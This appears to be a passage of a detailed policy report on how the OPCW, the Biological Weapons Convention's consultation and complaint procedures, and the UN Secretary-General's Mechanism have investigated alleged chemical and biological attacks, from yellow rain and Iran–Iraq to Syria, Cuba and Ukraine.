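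The mission interviews witnesses, collects samples and medical records, and visits sites when it can. It reports a chemical attack if it finds "reasonable grounds" to believe one took place. This standard requires a sufficient and reliable body of information but is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The mission is not allowed to say who was responsible. This limit probably helped keep Syria's consent, since the government could admit the investigators and still blame its enemies for any attack they found.

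The mission could be very slow. It received the chlorine cylinder from Kafr Zeita in April 2017 but took until 31 January 2022 to publish its conclusion that someone had used the cylinder as a weapon. By May 2026 the OPCW had moved the mission's work to a new Office of Special Missions, which was still studying allegations.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism and the Russian veto

In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW together, to identify those responsible for attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. The mandate ran for a year from 24 September, and the Council later extended it by another year. The United Nations (2016) lists the nine cases from 2014 and 2015 that the investigators chose.

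The investigators graded their evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming, and named a culprit only if it was at least sufficient. In 2016 they blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks, at Talmenes, Sarmin and Qmenas, and Islamic State for a mustard agent attack at Marea. They named nobody in the other five of their nine cases, which makes it unlikely that their only purpose was to incriminate Assad.

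The mechanism ended over the case of Khan Shaykhun, where sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people on 4 April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate on 24 October, two days before the investigators delivered a report blaming the Syrian government. It vetoed two more extensions on 16 and 17 November, the second for only 30 days, and the mandate then expired.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft had supposedly flown. Both were real weaknesses. Russia's request to postpone the October vote until everyone had read the report also seems reasonable. But Russia vetoed the extension again after reading the report, and closing the mechanism did not correct either weakness.

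### The vote in The Hague

After Russia used its veto in the Security Council, supporters of attribution turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. A special session in June 2018 adopted the decision described above by 82 votes to 24. Abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so 71 of those 106 votes would have been enough.

The decision required the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators in every case where the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons and the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not issued a report. The Investigation and Identification Team began this work in June 2019. It uses the same "reasonable grounds" standard as the mission. It cannot convict anyone, rule that a state has broken the treaty, or compel anyone to hand over evidence. It sends its reports to the Council and the UN Secretary-General,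 and its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal courts.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Who the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on the 24th and 30th, chlorine on the 25th | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
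| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The harm varied widely. The three attacks at Ltamenah affected at least 106 people, according to the findings that Al-Bab (2020) quotes. The chlorine on 25 March came from a cylinder that fell through a hospital roof. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that 12 people had symptoms at Saraqib and nobody died.

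### How the team identified a helicopter

The report on Kafr Zeita shows how investigators can work towards identifying a culprit without visiting the site. They had the cylinder, photographs from the day after the attack, 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files (OPCW, 2026).

The team first checked that the cylinder had released chlorine. Rust on its neck held seven times as much chloride as rust on its body, as expected if liquefied gas had poured from the top. The yellow paint contained an acid that forms when such paint meets reactive chlorine, and the neck had 21 times as much of it as the body. Chlorine had also stripped zinc from the brass valve and turned it red-brown, a colour that soon disappears under corrosion. The valve was still red-brown about 15 hours after the attack, so nobody could have brought in an old cylinder from an earlier strike.

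A ballistics expert then calculated from the damage that the cylinder had hit the ground almost vertically at about 120 metres per second. That is far too fast for a drop from the valley's sides, which rise only 20 to 30 metres, because an object dropped from 30 metres lands at about 24 metres per second. A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of drops from aircraft, and the results fitted either a helicopter at more than 550 metres or a fast, low aeroplane. However, 20 witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and the terrain would have forced an aeroplane onto a path that no witness described.

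Only a few types of helicopter flying over Syria in 2016 could have carried the weapon, and the team settled on the Mi-8/17. Of the 13 airbases within range, it ruled out six held by opposition forces, which had no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo's airport, which was unsuitable. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six. Witnesses and military experts pointed to Hama, where the air force had lent several of these helicopters to the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit.

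The team also argued that anyone staging the attack would have copied a weapon the army was known to use. The Kafr Zeita cylinder sat in a metal cradle with three fins, a design that nobody had documented before but that Syrian forces used repeatedly afterwards. This seems a strong argument against staging. The team reported that the high command had delegated authority to use chlorine, but could not establish who had ordered this attack.

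### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, was much deadlier and caused the worst dispute in the OPCW's history. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before the Fact-Finding Mission had reached the site. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, "likely" chlorine. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) notes that the mission called it only "possible" that the gas had come from two yellow cylinders found at the site. Syria and Russia denied that there had been a chemical attack.

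Two former inspectors disagreed with the mission. One, whom the OPCW calls Inspector A, concluded in an engineering assessment that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. Inspector B had objected in a June 2018 email that a draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. Al-Bab records that WikiLeaks posted the email on 23 November 2019 and five more documents on 14 December. One dissenter told a UN meeting that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" that a chemical attack had occurred, according to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020).

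The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people about the leak. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Inspector A had never belonged to the mission, although he had helped it take measurements and samples in Douma. After the mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders, Inspector A engaged university professors and gave them a USB drive containing highly protected files. Inspector B did belong to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus, because he had not completed the training for field work. Inspector B accepted the published interim report in writing and left the OPCW in August 2018.

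Neither man cooperated with the inquiry. It concluded that both had broken confidentiality rules, but it could not establish who had given the assessment to the website.

The inquiry weakened the two inspectors' claim to speak for the mission, which did most of its analysis in its last seven months. Inspector A had stopped helping the mission by then, and Inspector B was gone for most of that time. But the inquiry investigated a leak. It did not test whether Inspector A's engineering was right, which does not depend on whether Inspector A followed the confidentiality rules. The OPCW might have convinced more doubters if it had published a detailed technical reply at the time.

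In its January 2023 attribution report, the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the Tiger Forces' control had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). One ruptured on the roof of an apartment building, and the gas killed 43 people whom the team could name. The other broke through a roof into an empty apartment and leaked slowly. The team ran drop trials and modelled how the gas spread. It also examined the claim that rebels had staged the scene and found no concrete information to support it.

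Critics were not satisfied with the 2023 report. Robinson argues in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* that its conclusion is untenable because it repeats the anomalies the inspectors had identified without resolving them. The critics are right that the attribution team never entered the buildings, because Syria would not let it in, but the team's explanation still seems much better than theirs. Anyone who claims the attack was staged has to explain 43 deaths as well as two damaged cylinders, and the finding at Kafr Zeita makes it harder to treat an air-dropped cylinder as a rebel invention.

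### Sanctions

In July 2020 the Council responded to the team's first report by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and other privileges until the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures.

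Trapp and Tang write that the OPCW had never before explicitly declared that a party was violating the treaty's basic prohibitions. The suspension came about seven years after the first Fact-Finding Mission and did not make Assad's government cooperate.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later, a member of the attribution team entered Syria for the first time, as part of the Director-General's delegation. The new government gave the team original documents in September 2025 and handed 37 boxes of papers to OPCW staff in January and March 2026.

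Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 others may have been involved. By late May inspectors had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and found two chemical warfare agents in decaying buried barrels. They had to leave Syria in March because of the security situation, but in May a new team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

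Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, which a UN team investigated before any of these three bodies existed. Syria told the Security Council in June that it had helped with 32 visits and supplied more than 60,000 pages, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

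The OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September. This was the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November the state news agency reported that Syria had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

Syria regained its vote before most of this work was done. In late May it had not completed any of the three measures the Council had demanded in 2020, but the Conference had decided in November 2025 that the Council could restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made". The Council did so in July 2026. The change was probably sensible, since the old rule would have punished the new government for secrets it was helping to uncover. The Conference said its decision set no precedent, but a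 future government under suspension will surely cite the case anyway.

### Checking the earlier findings

Inspectors have now found weapons that Syria's declaration left out, which confirms that successive Directors-General were right to refuse to certify it as complete. A separate OPCW team had examined the declaration since 2014, and 19 of the 26 issues it raised were still open in May 2026.

The findings about who carried out particular attacks are harder to check. For Kafr Zeita, the team cites primary documents, probably including some from the new government, which consistently indicate that the Tiger Forces controlled helicopters at Hama. The earlier reports had described the same arrangement, so the documents support them too. The new authorities have an obvious interest in blaming Assad, but the documents match evidence the team already had from other sources. The team still did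 not visit Kafr Zeita, because of security and logistical problems, and its experts doubted that much evidence remained there.

The team concluded in 2020 that Syrian jets had dropped M4000 bombs filled with sarin at Ltamenah. The OPCW's May report does not identify the type of bombs found that month. If any were M4000s, they would show that the army had kept the weapon, but not that it had used one at Ltamenah. The report also describes no new evidence about Douma, where flight records or orders from the old regime might do more to settle the argument than another study of the cylinders.

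A fuller comparison requires the complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions that the OPCW had begun by March 2026. In May the organisation estimated that its work in Syria would need another €12.5 million for 2027. Some evidence has already gone missing. In January inspectors visited locations near Aleppo, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

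## Consultation and complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention

A state that suspects a breach of the BWC cannot call on an organisation with staff, laboratories and a budget, like the one that investigated in Syria. It can ask for a meeting of all the parties under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Cuba called for a meeting in 1997 and Russia in 2022. Both accused the United States, and Russia then made the only Article VI complaint in the treaty's history. The only international means of investigating on the ground is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which covers the use of biological weapons but not laboratory work on them.

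### What the two articles allow

Article V obliges parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving "any problems" that arise under the treaty, either directly or through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN. Zanders (2023) writes in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* that the negotiators took some of this wording from the 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed but left out its verification provisions. According to Zanders, the legal expert Jozef Goldblat objected in 1972 that direct consultation was redundant between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries at war.

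The article does not explain how to call a meeting or what the meeting may do, so the parties worked this out at their review conferences, held about every five years. In 1980 they agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all parties. In 1986 they added that states should cooperate with the meeting and could ask for specialised help through the UN. The timetable dates from 1991, according to the UN Geneva Library. A state sends its request to one of the depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which keep the treaty's official documents. The depositaries must hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make the arrangements, and the formal consultative meeting within 60 days of the request.

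Only the states that attend a consultative meeting pay for it, so a government with little interest in the dispute has a reason to stay away. The accused state should give a "specific and timely" answer, but it has no fixed deadline like the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under Article VI, a party that "finds" another in breach may complain to the Security Council, and must include all possible evidence. The Council "may initiate" an investigation, and every party has promised to cooperate with it. Zanders notes that the article demands a lot of certainty from the accuser and little from the Council. The accuser must already have found a breach before it can request the investigation that might establish one. Negotiators also drafted a Security Council resolution that would have committed the Council to act on complaints without a veto, but eventually dropped it.

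### Cuba and the crop-spraying aircraft

On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying aircraft crossed Cuba with permission. It was flying from Florida to Colombia via Grand Cayman to join a programme against drug production. It released a visible cloud over Cuba. On 18 December the authorities in Matanzas province noticed *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, and it quickly spread around the island. Cuba concluded that the aircraft had released the insects.

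Cuba asked for an explanation on 26 December. The United States replied on 2 February 1997 that the pilot had seen a Cuban commercial aircraft below him and had used his smoke generator to mark his position. Cuba did not accept this. In late March it informed the UN Secretary-General of the infestation and asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for help fighting it. In a note to the Secretary-General on 28 April, it accused the United States of biological warfare. The State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation" and repeated its explanation. Cuba also raised the matter in the UN Disarmament Commission, which took no action. On 30 June, Cuba asked Russia to call a meeting under Article V.

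Some states doubted that the BWC covered insects. A British draft of 1969 had mentioned death and disease caused by "infection or infestation", but the final treaty omits this phrase. According to The Trench, Zanders's research site, these states agreed to hear Cuba without settling the question. The United States was among them, and its delegate said that the meeting was not "a gathering to define the convention".

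The informal meeting took place on 31 July, and the formal one in Geneva from 25 to 27 August. Ian Soutar, the British ambassador, chaired the formal meeting, with six vice-chairs from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia. Eighty-one parties attended. On the first day, Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their case and then made a further statement. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting did not take up the request.

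States then disagreed about whether the consultation was complete. The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) describes two groups without naming or counting their members. One thought the meeting had not had time to resolve everything, while the other thought that states had met their duty to consult simply by holding it. As a compromise, any party could send written observations, including those of its own technical experts, by 27 September, and Soutar would report by the end of the year.

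Only 12 states did so by Zanders's count, or 13 according to the UN Geneva Library, about 15% of those that had attended. Soutar and the vice-chairs met three more times. On 15 December, Soutar wrote to all parties that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", and blamed the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, among other things. He added that the experience showed the treaty needed an effective protocol, which states were then negotiating.

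### Weighing the Cuban evidence

Both governments agreed that the aircraft had crossed Cuba and released something, but they disagreed about what it was. Cuba's case depended heavily on the insects appearing 58 days after the flight. That interval is consistent with a deliberate release, but also with insects arriving on imported plants or an infestation that nobody had noticed before December. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* reports that no "direct causal link" could be established between the alleged attack and the infestation.

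The American explanation was simple and did not change, but it left open the obvious technical question of whether the aircraft's spraying equipment could have spread live insects or their eggs. The Trench observes that Cuba does not seem to have challenged the United States to prove that the equipment could not do so, and that the Americans did not address the matter in their presentations.

The United States could also have asked for an independent genetic analysis of the insects' origin. If the Cuban insects had matched a population on a neighbouring island, an accidental arrival would have looked much more likely. A match with insects from Florida would have given Cuba's allegation only limited support, because a pest can also spread from Florida accidentally. An accident seems the better explanation on the evidence the two sides presented, but nobody carried out the tests that might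 have confirmed it.

Cuba could have asked the Secretary-General to investigate, since it alleged an actual attack, or gone to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, but it did neither. According to The Trench, the meeting managed the conflict well because the two governments more or less agreed to disagree and dropped the matter. That is a fair defence of the procedure, but it would apply equally well if the accusation had been true.

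### Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure former Soviet weapons sites and give Soviet weapons scientists other work. This programme later supported public health laboratories in several former Soviet republics. In Ukraine it operated under a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and the Ukrainian health ministry. Articles calling the Ukrainian laboratories part of a weapons programme had appeared online since at least 2013.

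On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it had found signs of an emergency clean-up meant to hide a military biological programme. Ukrainian scientists had destroyed pathogens on the advice of the World Health Organization, to prevent an accident if the fighting reached their laboratories or untrained soldiers handled the samples. Russia took its allegations to the Security Council three times that spring. Each time, UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

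Russia sent the United States a note on 13 June asking for a reply within ten days. The United States answered on 23 June that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused to send them, and on 29 June it requested a consultative meeting. Although the treaty did not require Russia to consult the United States or Ukraine first, a government that wanted answers would probably have sent legible copies.

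The formal meeting opened with a short procedural session on 26 August, two days before the 60-day limit. György Molnár, the Hungarian ambassador, chaired the substantive consultations from 5 to 9 September. The meeting was private and had no summary records, but states could publish their own papers and produced more than 70.

Russia concentrated on four matters, according to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*:

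- an American patent that Russia said could be used in biological warfare
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that seemed to have little to do with common local diseases
- a Turkish drone with a system that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- the American military funding

None of this amounts to evidence of a weapon. A patent shows that someone had an idea, and anyone can read it. The source of the money was public, as were many of the documents that Russia described as classified, some of which had been on the website of the US embassy in Kyiv for years. The microbe collections were the most serious point, because a laboratory might keep an unusual strain for a bad reason, although it might also need one to recognise a disease that is rare locally. The BWC allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, so an outsider would have to know what the laboratory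 did with them to judge whether it had complied.

Ukraine and the United States replied with statements and technical presentations. In its *Statement by Canada to Formal Article V Consultative Meeting* (2022), Canada found them persuasive and called the American-supported work "fully consistent" with the treaty.

Lentzos sorted the other participants by what they said or published. Eight states, including China, Cuba and Iran, supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought the United States and Ukraine had questions to answer. Forty-two states rejected the allegations. Twelve took no side but expressed support for the treaty, and 25 published no view. News reports described a 35 to 7 split against Russia. Lentzos considers this accurate but misleading, because only Russia, and none of the seven, said that the United States or Ukraine had broken the treaty.

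Russia's delegation seems not to have expected to be persuaded. Zanders writes that it kept raising new matters while Ukraine and the United States answered those they had been told about. On 5 September, before the two countries had finished replying, delegates discovered that Russia was seeking co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome. At the end of the week, the head of the Russian delegation said that most of Russia's claims had "gone unanswered" and that states should use every instrument in the treaty, including Article VI.

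### The complaint to the Security Council

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October 2022 with a 310-page dossier and a draft resolution. The dossier contained the same information Russia had given the consultative meeting. The resolution would have created a commission of inquiry of the Security Council's 15 members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had to report by 30 November, four weeks after the vote.

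The draft did not specify who would chair the commission, how it would gather evidence or whether it would visit Ukraine. Russia's ambassador spoke of "dispatching" it, which was the only hint of a visit. A visit would have been difficult because a UN team could not enter the occupied laboratories without Ukraine's permission. Russian forces had also controlled the laboratories for months, so nobody could have relied on the chain of custody. Several Council members suggested adding a precise mandate and working methods, but according to unofficial accounts, Russia did not consider this.

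On 2 November China and Russia voted for the draft resolution, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. It needed nine votes in favour and got two. The ten elected members all abstained, as they had agreed beforehand, although their views differed. Gabon had said that someone should investigate the allegations, while Albania had called the evidence "nothing".

Because the draft fell short of the nine votes it needed, the Council did not have to decide whether a permanent member could have vetoed it. Permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. Zanders thinks the vote was procedural, because Russia had asked the Council to set up a commission, not to rule on the complaint itself. At least one permanent member's lawyers disagreed. If a future Council accepted Zanders's view, the United States or Russia could not veto a commission to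 investigate its own conduct, so the permanent members would have good reason to resist it.

Norway objected that Russia had both made the complaint and written the resolution that dealt with it. Russia could do this only because it sits on the Council. Most parties to the BWC do not, so they would have to lodge a complaint and hope that a member took it up.

A separate proposal, the Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, called for a group of government experts to write rules between 2022 and 2026 for Article VI investigations. States need such rules, and the 2022 dispute showed how hard it is to invent them while a dispute is under way. But the group would have worked by consensus, so Russia could have blocked any rule it disliked.

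### Why neither meeting reached a finding

The two cases differed in almost everything except the result.

| | Cuba, 1997 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | United States | United States and Ukraine |
| Allegation | An attack with insects | Weapons work in laboratories |
| Contact before the request | Exchanges with the United States over six months | One exchange with the United States; apparently none with Ukraine |
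| Parties attending | 81 | 89 |
| Published record | A procedural report and a follow-up letter | A report and more than 70 papers |
| Result of the meeting | No definitive conclusion | No consensus on the outcome |
| Next step | None | Complaint to the Security Council, which rejected an inquiry |

The official reports of the two meetings share their main sentences. In 1997 the parties welcomed the fact that Cuba and the United States "had sought to clarify their positions", and noted that the consultation had followed the 1991 rules. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) repeats this wording with the names changed. Every government at the meetings, including the accuser and the accused, could accept it.

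Because decisions required consensus, the parties could not find that the United States had broken the treaty unless it agreed, and could not clear it unless its accuser, first Cuba and later Russia, agreed that the accusation was wrong. The 42 states that rejected Russia's allegations in 2022 could therefore say so individually, but could not turn their view into a decision.

States at the 2022 meeting might have been able to force a vote. The Trench points out that the rules of procedure allowed a decision by special majority if states still disagreed 48 hours after someone had asked for a vote. The final report mentions no such vote. A 48-hour delay would have been awkward with only four days of consultations. Governments may also have worried that clearing the United States by majority vote would set a precedent for condemning another state the same way.

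A vote would have given the parties a decision but no new facts. Neither meeting sent anyone to examine an insect, an aircraft or a laboratory, so the delegates could judge only the evidence the two sides chose to show them.

### The protocol that would have created inspections

The parties began to look for a remedy in 1991, when they asked a group of experts to examine possible verification measures. A second body, the Ad Hoc Group, then began negotiating a legally binding protocol. By September 1997, a few weeks after the Cuban meeting, the group had text for all but two of 23 articles, although much of the text was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

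Tibor Tóth, who chaired the talks, described the disagreements in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1997). Some states wanted declarations of relevant laboratories, random visits to check them, and investigations of suspected breaches. Others would accept declarations and investigations but doubted the value of visits, which might expose biotechnology companies' secrets without catching violators. Tóth conceded that biological weapons were "easy to develop, easy to hide and difficult to identify".

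A small organisation with a couple of dozen experts might cost $20–30 million a year, and a more elaborate one $60–80 million. States also had to agree on how to start an investigation, which had taken a long time to settle for chemical weapons.

Two other disputes, over definitions and export controls, had little to do with inspectors. At least one country wanted precise definitions of the banned microbes and quantities, but many others feared that anything missing from a list would look legal. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to replace the export controls that richer states applied to biological equipment, but several industrialised countries insisted on keeping them.

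The talks on verification stopped in 2001, when the United States refused to support the draft they had produced. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that discussion has largely stagnated since then, and that some experts increasingly doubt verification is possible. The same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell a legitimate project from a covert one.

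This is a good reason not to expect certainty from an inspection, but a weaker reason not to have inspectors. They could compare a laboratory's microbes, records and equipment with its stated work, and ask staff to explain any discrepancies. A report of such findings would have been useful in 2022 to the 37 states that had taken no side or kept silent.

An inspection provided for by the treaty might not have satisfied Russia. In 2018 Georgia let a group of foreign experts visit a laboratory that Russia had long accused of weapons work. Russia declined an invitation to join them, on the grounds that such visits had no formal status under the treaty. A state could not use that excuse to ignore an inspection that the treaty provided for, but it could still find other reasons to refuse.

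The convention has no inspectors, so the parties rely mainly on annual reports about their own laboratories and activities. The reports are voluntary, and 99 of the 184 parties submitted one in 2022. No collective body analyses them, and many stay confidential. When UN officials told the Security Council that they knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine, Russia replied, correctly, that the officials were relying on these reports and could not check them.

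### The American promise of an AI system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had ended the protocol talks. According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought other governments should treat the speech as a political opening, even though no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem by itself.

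The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes what followed. Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and his government published no plan. When the parties met in Geneva that December, the United States submitted no working paper on it but held a lunchtime event. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, told the event that AI might help states with their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

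By late 2026 there was no public sign of the system. The uses DiNanno listed could still help, especially for small governments that struggle to complete their reports, but they would have done little to resolve the disputes of 1997 and 2022. Software could have read Russia's 310 pages in minutes, but the dozens of governments that had already read them lacked independent evidence from the laboratories and a body that could decide what that evidence meant.

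### The talks in 2026

The 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with seven subjects that include compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus. It did not finish in December 2025 as it had hoped, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was to consider its report. A further session in February 2026 made "modest progress", according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

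The ninth session, in August, went better after a bad start. On the first day, delegations reopened passages they had already accepted in informal talks, and the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". By the end of the week, he had marked 93.5% of the draft report green (formally agreed by states) or yellow (informally agreed), according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

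That figure probably makes agreement look closer than it was. States have accepted each green passage only on the assumption that they will accept the whole report, so a single refusal can undo all of it. The unsettled parts included the role of consensus in the new bodies and the trade restrictions that importing and exporting countries have argued about for decades. Most delegations supported the general direction of the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States also had questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

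Even if adopted in full, the draft would set up another working group on verification rather than an inspectorate. The group would be open to all parties and would develop possible measures. The more immediate gains would be two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote international cooperation.

The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, leaving it five days to finish before its mandate ran out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The next review conference is due in 2027, and Meyer has told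 delegates that any decision not ready to take effect there might have to wait until the following one, in 2032.

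## The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN Secretary-General can send investigators to the scene of an alleged chemical or biological attack without a vote in the Security Council. The mechanism has no inspectors or laboratories of its own, so the Secretary-General must borrow them from governments, and also needs the consent of the country where the attack allegedly happened. UN teams have investigated chemical attacks since the 1980s, most recently in Syria in 2013. No state has yet invoked the mechanism over an alleged biological attack.

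### Yellow rain

The mechanism grew partly out of an accusation that the UN failed to settle. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig gave a speech in Berlin accusing the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, 2001). According to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), Haig said that Laotian and Vietnamese forces were using the toxins against Hmong villagers and resistance fighters in Laos and against the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Refugees described a yellow substance falling from the sky.

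In December 1980 the General Assembly had asked for an investigation of reports of chemical warfare, and a group of experts under an Egyptian general, Esmat Ezz, was already at work. The experts could not enter the countries where the attacks had allegedly taken place, so they went to Pakistan and Thailand, where they interviewed refugees, took blood and urine samples, and accepted samples that other people said they had collected in the war zones.

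The US Mission to the United Nations' cable *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1 December 1982) reproduces the experts' conclusions. Two Hmong refugees said that yellow powder had hit them two weeks before, but their skin condition turned out to be a fungal infection at least three months old. Another refugee handed over poisoned sand that was probably a commercial product. Governments had submitted test results showing the fungal toxin T-2 in blood and urine. The experts accepted that these people might have been exposed to it, but could not tell whether it came from a weapon or occurred naturally.

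The expert group concluded that the allegations were unproven, but that it could not disregard "circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use" of some toxic chemical, so both sides could quote its findings in their favor. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), from an American diplomatic history association, states that the UN found the accusations false, although the experts had called them only unproven. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Poison War* criticized the experts' "lethargic pace" at the time.

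Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist, offered a better explanation of the yellow spots. Asian honey bees leave the hive in swarms to defecate, and their droppings fall as a yellowish-brown shower full of pollen. Katz and Singer (2022) point out in *Yellow Rain* that this theory explains only the reports of yellow rain, not every allegation from the region. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. Bees still seem by far the most likely source of the yellow spots, and a team that reached a village within a few days could have examined some under a microscope. The UN experts heard about a yellow substance in two Thai villages in October 1982, far too late for such a test, because it had appeared in February.

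### The war between Iran and Iraq

In resolution 37/98 of 13 December 1982, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate possible violations of the Geneva Protocol reported by any member state. The BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004) dates the mandate from this resolution.

In March 1984, at Iran's request and after consulting Iraq, the Secretary-General appointed a team of specialists, according to the summary of the United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General* (1986). The specialists found that aircraft had dropped bombs containing mustard agent and the nerve agent tabun, but did not say whose aircraft they were.

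The following year the Secretary-General sent a doctor, Manuel Dominguez, to examine Iranian soldiers in European hospitals. He reported that mustard gas had injured them and that most of them described bombs falling from aircraft (*Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*). In 1986 another mission reported that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. Iran later counted eight missions during the war, in a letter that the United Nations (2002) circulated.

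These missions got much further than the yellow rain inquiry, mainly because Iran wanted investigators to see its wounded soldiers and the craters, whereas Laos and its allies were the accused and did not want to admit them. Despite the findings, Iraq kept using chemical weapons until the war ended in August 1988.

### The mandate and the guidelines

The General Assembly renewed and broadened the mandate in resolution 42/37 C of 30 November 1987. Many accounts date the mechanism from then, including one by PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute. The Security Council added its support in Resolution 620 on 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. The Council encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate promptly and promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again. This committed the Council only to discussing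 measures, which any permanent member could still veto.

Six experts, from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States, then wrote detailed guidelines, again with Ezz as chairman. According to their report, the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), the main debate was about how to get information in time. The experts looked for a way to make a site visit obligatory once certain conditions were met, and for the strongest possible commitment from states to admit the team. They eventually wrote every provision as a recommendation, because each state could decide whether to accept it. The General Assembly endorsed the guidelines on 4 December 1990.

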